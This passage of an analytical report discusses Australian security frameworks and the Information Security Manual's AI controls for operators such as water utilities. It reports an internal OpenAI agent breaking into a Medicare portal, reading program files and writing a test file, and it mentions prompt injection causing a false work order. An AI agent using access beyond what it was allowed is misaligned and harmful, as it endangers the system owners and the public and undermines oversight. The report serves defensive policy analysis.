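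Horlyck suggested in June that AI agents might get their own chapter. He told iTnews that software identities acting on a network have distinct access requirements and that prompt injection differs enough from conventional threats to need separate treatment. The October launch did not include such a chapter, though the series can grow. A dedicated chapter would be easier for operators to find, but it might encourage them to hand the subject to a specialist team that doesn't control access to the work-order system. An AI section in each chapter would avoid that.

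### A framework that may retire at the deadline

In June, Horlyck expected the Directorate to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months and to retire it in about 24, which would be mid-2028. The enhanced rules require compliance with a named framework by 10 June 2028. An operator that chooses the Essential Eight could therefore spend two years reaching level two, only for the Directorate to retire the framework around the same time.

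In October, Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, told iTnews that work on a regulatory timetable would take the next year or two. The Directorate advises organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes. Both frameworks stay on its website in the meantime, and government agencies will be assessed against both in 2027.

Crowe promised "no wasted investment" for organisations that had followed the Essential Eight. The Directorate is more cautious in its guidance, advising them to check their existing controls against the new framework and not to assume that the two are equivalent. An operator that has already reached level one can reasonably continue, since patching, backups and strong log-ins will be useful under any framework. An operator that is starting from nothing and already has AI agents has a better case for ISO/IEC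 27001, which has no announced end date and allows extra controls.

### AI controls in the Information Security Manual

The Directorate's most detailed requirements for AI are in its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of security controls that government agencies must follow and other organisations may use. Ghaith Kayed traces the growth of the manual's AI controls in IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. The early controls covered prompt injection and the storage of models in formats that cannot run code. The December 2025 edition added many more controls, and updates followed in March and June 2026.

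The table sorts the controls he describes by hazard.

| Hazard | Controls in the manual | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Measures to mitigate it, validation of data, filtering of output | A filter can fail, and an email has no fixed form to validate |
| Weight theft | Limits on the rate of requests and on computing resources | These slow copying through the interface, but not the theft of the file |
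| Compromised models | Safe file formats, checks on the integrity of models and training data, documents describing each model | Data that was poisoned before the supplier's first check |
| Insecure integrations | Fine-grained permissions, access based on roles | Tools that an employee connects without approval |

Since March 2026, the manual has also required boards or executive committees to ensure that AI is secure, controllable and under human supervision. Another March control bars the use of an organisation's data to train AI models unless the data's owners give informed and explicit consent. A utility could copy that control into its contract with an AI supplier.

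ISM-2123, one of the June controls, requires an organisation to delete prompts and outputs securely when someone removes a chat session from an AI application. This protects sensitive material but could destroy the evidence of why the assistant created a false work order. Kayed notes that deletion has to fit with record-keeping and legal duties. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests a separate log of identifiers and hashes, which would survive the deletion without keeping the text.

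In June the manual also gained three controls under which suitable AI models "are used" to help detect incidents, assess vulnerabilities and test software. It also began counting AI systems as software developers, so an organisation has to consider whether a programming agent has enough security knowledge for its task. The manual does not explain how to measure that knowledge or what makes a model suitable.

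Kayed reports that the manual marks the new AI controls as not applicable to the Essential Eight maturity model. A water company that chooses the Essential Eight to satisfy the CIRMP rules is therefore legally bound by the Directorate's requirements for patching and log-ins but not by its AI controls. It would have to adopt those voluntarily, perhaps to meet the duty on emerging technology. They would suit that purpose because the regulator would find it awkward to reject controls written by the government's own cyber security agency.

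### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while researching spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, runs the website and learned of the intrusion late.

The OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* said the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI added in a later notice that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or log-in credentials, and the government called the impact minor.

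Emails tabled in parliament allow a fairly exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
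| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Services Australia received notice 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. By comparison, an operator covered by the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act must report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to notice the email and four more days to confirm the flaw, so the vulnerable site stayed online for more than five days after the warning. An operator can shorten its own response by continuously monitoring the email address that receives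 warnings and authorising someone to take a system offline immediately.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He also supported mandatory disclosure.

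### Planned duties for AI developers

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that AI companies would face mandatory safeguards in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One is that agencies consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of the rules. The review also suggested making it an offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

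Developers of the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with significant penalties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not set a start date or defined which companies or models would be covered. The government had also not promised to limit how authorities could use what a company discloses. Without such a limit, a developer's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, had spoken in September of introducing bills by the end of the year and passing them in early 2027.

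These duties would fall on developers and would not change operators' obligations. The requirement for security controls could eventually bring the theft of model weights under Australian law, including theft from a supplier's data centre, which the CIRMP rules do not cover. Incident reports would go to the government, so a utility that wants to hear promptly about a fault in its assistant would still need a clause in its contract.

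### The case for fixing the fundamentals first

The government's general advice on AI in 2026 was to improve ordinary security. In a mandatory advisory, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department directed them to the Essential Eight and the Information Security Manual, and treated AI tools as a medium-term step. Its reason was that AI had cut the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use by attackers from days to hours.

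Security agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) gave similar advice in June. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* lists their priorities, including exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, strengthening access controls and testing recovery plans.

Events support using this advice to defend against attackers who use AI. In October 2026, the government had to take several websites offline for urgent patching after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected site. Retiring the portal earlier would have removed it as a target for any kind of intruder.

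Audits suggest that many organisations have a long way to go. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance* collects findings from the Australian National Audit Office:

- In 2023 it found "ongoing low levels of cyber resilience" among many federal agencies.
- In 2024 it rated the controls of Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, only partly effective.
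- More recently, it found that the Department of Parliamentary Services fell short on seven of eight key controls, although it had been obliged for years to reach level two.

The OpenAI agent entered a Services Australia portal, which may be related to the auditors' findings about the agency, but Information Age does not connect the two. The audits cover federal agencies, so they are only indirect evidence about water or power companies. Adding a ninth control would probably do little for an organisation that fails seven of the existing eight. The audits also show that organisations can miss a maturity level they are legally required to reach, so the 2028 deadline may not ensure compliance either.

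### Where the fundamentals fall short

The advice to fix the fundamentals addresses attackers who use AI, and it does little to protect an AI system that the organisation has installed itself. In guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that poorly designed AI can open new attack paths through excessive access, reliance on untrusted input, or automated actions without safeguards. The maintenance assistant in its original form largely fits that description.

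IDM's *Rethinking the Essential Eight* argues for an "Essential Ten" with two new strategies, one to protect the integrity of AI systems and one to record where their data came from. The proposal would help with compromised models and includes testing for hostile input, but neither strategy restricts what an assistant can do after an attack succeeds. The largest confirmed losses through AI products, in the Drift and Vercel cases, came from stolen tokens with broad permissions, and the new strategies would have done little about those.

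Those cases also show that the Essential Eight does not fully cover the fundamentals of security. Keeping an inventory of connected applications, giving every account narrow permissions and being able to revoke tokens quickly are all ordinary practice, but the Essential Eight barely covers them because it was designed for networks of office computers. Much of what an assistant needs is this broader set of fundamentals. Only a few measures are specific to AI: keeping untrusted text from triggering actions, storing models in formats that cannot run code, and recording a model's inputs.

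The audit findings are a good reason not to give every organisation a longer list of controls. However, an AI control could be limited to organisations that have connected an AI system to something important, so the others would have no extra work. The water utility would have to limit the assistant's permissions before switching it on. If its staff were too far behind on patching to do that, the utility could avoid the risk by delaying the assistant, which it can't do with flaws in its existing computers.
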